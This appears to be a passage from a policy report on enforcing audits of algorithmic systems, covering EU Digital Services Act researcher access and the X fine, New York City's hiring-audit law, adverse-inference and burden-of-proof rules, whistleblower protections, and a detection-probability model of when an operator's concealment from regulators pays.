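Unlike the AI Act, the Digital Services Act gives approved outside researchers a right to request data from very large platforms. Goanta and colleagues explain that researchers can get platforms' internal data only to study "systemic risks" in the EU or the measures against them. The law gives examples of systemic risks but doesn't define the term. Researchers apply to the regulator in the country where the platform is established. Most of the large platforms are in Ireland or the Netherlands, so Goanta and colleagues warn that those two countries' regulators could end up with most of the caseload.

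In December 2025, the Commission issued its first fine under this law, €120 million against X for three breaches. X's terms barred eligible researchers from collecting public data independently, and its application process put unnecessary obstacles in their way. Its advertising archive lacked basic facts such as the subject of an ad and who had paid for it. The third breach was the blue check mark, which misled users about whether X had verified an account. X appealed to the EU's General Court.

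In October 2025 the Commission also preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to get public data, which fits the gaps researchers had measured in both companies' interfaces. A preliminary finding carries no fine, and the company can reply before the Commission decides. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine the company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. TikTok settled a separate case about its advertising archive by making commitments, which became binding in December 2025.

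The X case shows that an operator can be fined for obstructing outside checks even if nobody proves what the checks would have found. The fine came two years after the investigation opened, and researchers who wanted to study an election in the meantime had to work without the data.

### Hiring audits in New York City

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use automated hiring tools to hire an independent auditor for a yearly bias audit, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. Few people check whether the audits are done. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day can count as a separate violation.

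Lucas Wright and colleagues searched the websites of 391 employers in early 2024 and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. They could not conclude that the other employers had broken the law, because it covers only tools that largely replace or outweigh human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether their tools do. An employer that quietly decides it is exempt looks the same from outside as one that uses no such tool.

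The city relied mainly on complaints. According to a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller, the responsible department received two complaints about these tools in two years. Job applicants seldom know that a program has ranked them, so the small number of complaints is weak evidence that employers were complying. The department reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same 32 and found at least 17 possible violations. The auditors also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and three quarters of them never reached the right department.

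### When a court can hold missing evidence against an operator

If an operator deletes a record, a court can sometimes assume that the record would have hurt the operator's case. This assumption, called an adverse inference, reduces the benefit of deletion because the operator may end up as badly off as if it had kept the record.

In US federal courts, Rule 37(e) applies when a party loses electronic information that it should have kept for a lawsuit, and the loss happened because it did not take reasonable steps to preserve the information. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures to remedy that harm. The judge can tell the jury to assume the lost information was unfavorable to the party that lost it only after finding that the party intended to deprive the other side of the information.

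That protects a careless lender whose backups failed, which seems fair. But it makes the remedy depend on why the record is missing, and investigators often cannot establish the reason.

Courts sometimes let juries hold missing records against the party that failed to keep them. In *Epic v. Google*, Google had a duty to preserve evidence but let employees' internal chats disappear after 24 hours. The judge told the jury it could infer that the lost messages would have been unfavourable to Google. The jury found for Epic in December 2023, but it had plenty of other evidence, and nobody can tell how much the missing chats mattered.

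Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, a court presumes that a product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence that the court ordered it to produce, whether or not the failure was intentional. The defendant can try to rebut this presumption. The directive would help someone injured by an AI system, but not someone refused a loan, because discrimination alone doesn't count as damage under it.

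An older ruling, *Danfoss* (1989), is more relevant to the lender's case. Women at a Danish company earned on average 6.85 percent less than men, under a pay system that employees could not understand. The Court of Justice held that if a pay system totally lacks transparency and a worker shows such a gap across a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that the system isn't discriminatory. EU rules on sex and race discrimination in services also shift the burden of proof once a claimant shows enough to suggest discrimination. A court that applied the same reasoning to loans could require a lender with an unreadable log to prove that the 20-point gap isn't discriminatory, but the applicants would still need the approval rates to show the gap.

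### Employees, inspectors and whistleblowers

Shareholders ultimately pay a company's fine, while the manager who ordered the concealment may already have collected a bonus. Personal liability puts that manager at risk too. Under US law, anyone who destroys or falsifies records to obstruct a federal investigation faces up to 20 years in prison. In 2017, a US court sentenced the Volkswagen manager Oliver Schmidt to seven years for his part in the emissions conspiracy. The threat of prison also makes helpers harder to find, since an engineer asked to build a second model for auditors would risk prison for the company's benefit.

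Unannounced inspections give operators less time to prepare. The law firm CMS explains that the AI Act brings AI systems under the EU's general market surveillance regulation. That regulation allows unannounced inspections and lets officials obtain products under a cover identity and take them apart. Authorities may use both powers remotely for AI systems. Regulators could then send disguised queries, which a determined operator finds hardest to recognise, although whether officials could pose as loan applicants is untested. If the operator already runs a second model for auditors, inspectors would have to examine the servers that handle real customers.

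Whistleblowers can reveal where to look, which none of these powers does reliably. Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act. The directive bans retaliation and lets people report directly to an authority. If a worker loses their job after reporting a breach, the employer has to prove that the dismissal had another cause. The directive doesn't provide for rewards, whereas the US financial regulator, the SEC, pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million.

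Richard Roll's account of remote access to Horizon and the 2021 disclosures about Facebook's ranking formula both came from former employees, after outsiders had been unable for years to establish the same facts. Legal protection for whistleblowers can't restore a career, however, and many people who know about a concealment took part in it.

### When concealment pays

For an operator that cares only about money, concealment pays when

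G > p × F

where G is the gain from concealment, p is the chance of detection and F is the penalty.

Suppose a large lender has a turnover of €400 million. A regulator asks for access to its model, and the lender alters the answers so that a 20-point gap looks like 10. This saves the €2 million it would have spent replacing the model. If the regulator finds out, it imposes the maximum fine for misleading information, €7.5 million. The lender breaks even when p, the probability that the regulator finds out, is 2 ÷ 7.5, or about 27 percent.

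| What could expose the lender | Chance of detection | Expected fine |
|---|---|---|
| An accident or a lucky guess | 10% (assumed) | €0.75 million |
| Ten employees who know, each with a 5 percent chance of reporting it | 40% | €3.0 million |
| Comparing 127 decision letters from group B with the altered answers | 94% | €7.1 million |

The lender would cheat only in the first case. A fine above €20 million would also deter it in that case, but only a legislature can raise the fine, so collecting 127 letters is probably easier.

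Suppose an honest answer would expose another breach and bring the lender a further fine of €15 million. Concealment then saves €17 million, and a lender that is caught pays both fines, or €22.5 million. The break-even chance of detection rises to about 76 percent, so the ten employees are no longer enough to deter the lender. Heavy fines for the underlying breach can thus encourage concealment unless the penalty for concealment rises too. Article 99 allows authorities to take cooperation into account, so they can soften this effect by reducing fines for operators that cooperate.

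The formula simplifies the choice real operators face. Regulators rarely impose the maximum fine, and a tenth of it would be below €2 million even if detection were certain. But a lender caught deceiving its supervisor could also lose customers, investors or its licence, which might cost it far more than €7.5 million. Reputation matters less to a company whose customers can't switch to a competitor.

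Nobody knows p either, so its deterrent effect depends on the lender's own estimate. Managers who have concealed something for five years without consequences may think p is close to zero, even if a new auditor has just started collecting letters. Regulators can correct such estimates by publicising the cases they catch and auditing some companies at random.

The formula is weakest when the operator is the state. The AI Act lets each member state decide how far its authorities can fine public bodies, and such a fine mostly moves public money from one account to another. The Dutch tax authority had no competitors, so it could not lose customers to them. The British government owns the Post Office, and taxpayers have paid more than £1 billion in compensation to people harmed by the Horizon scandal.
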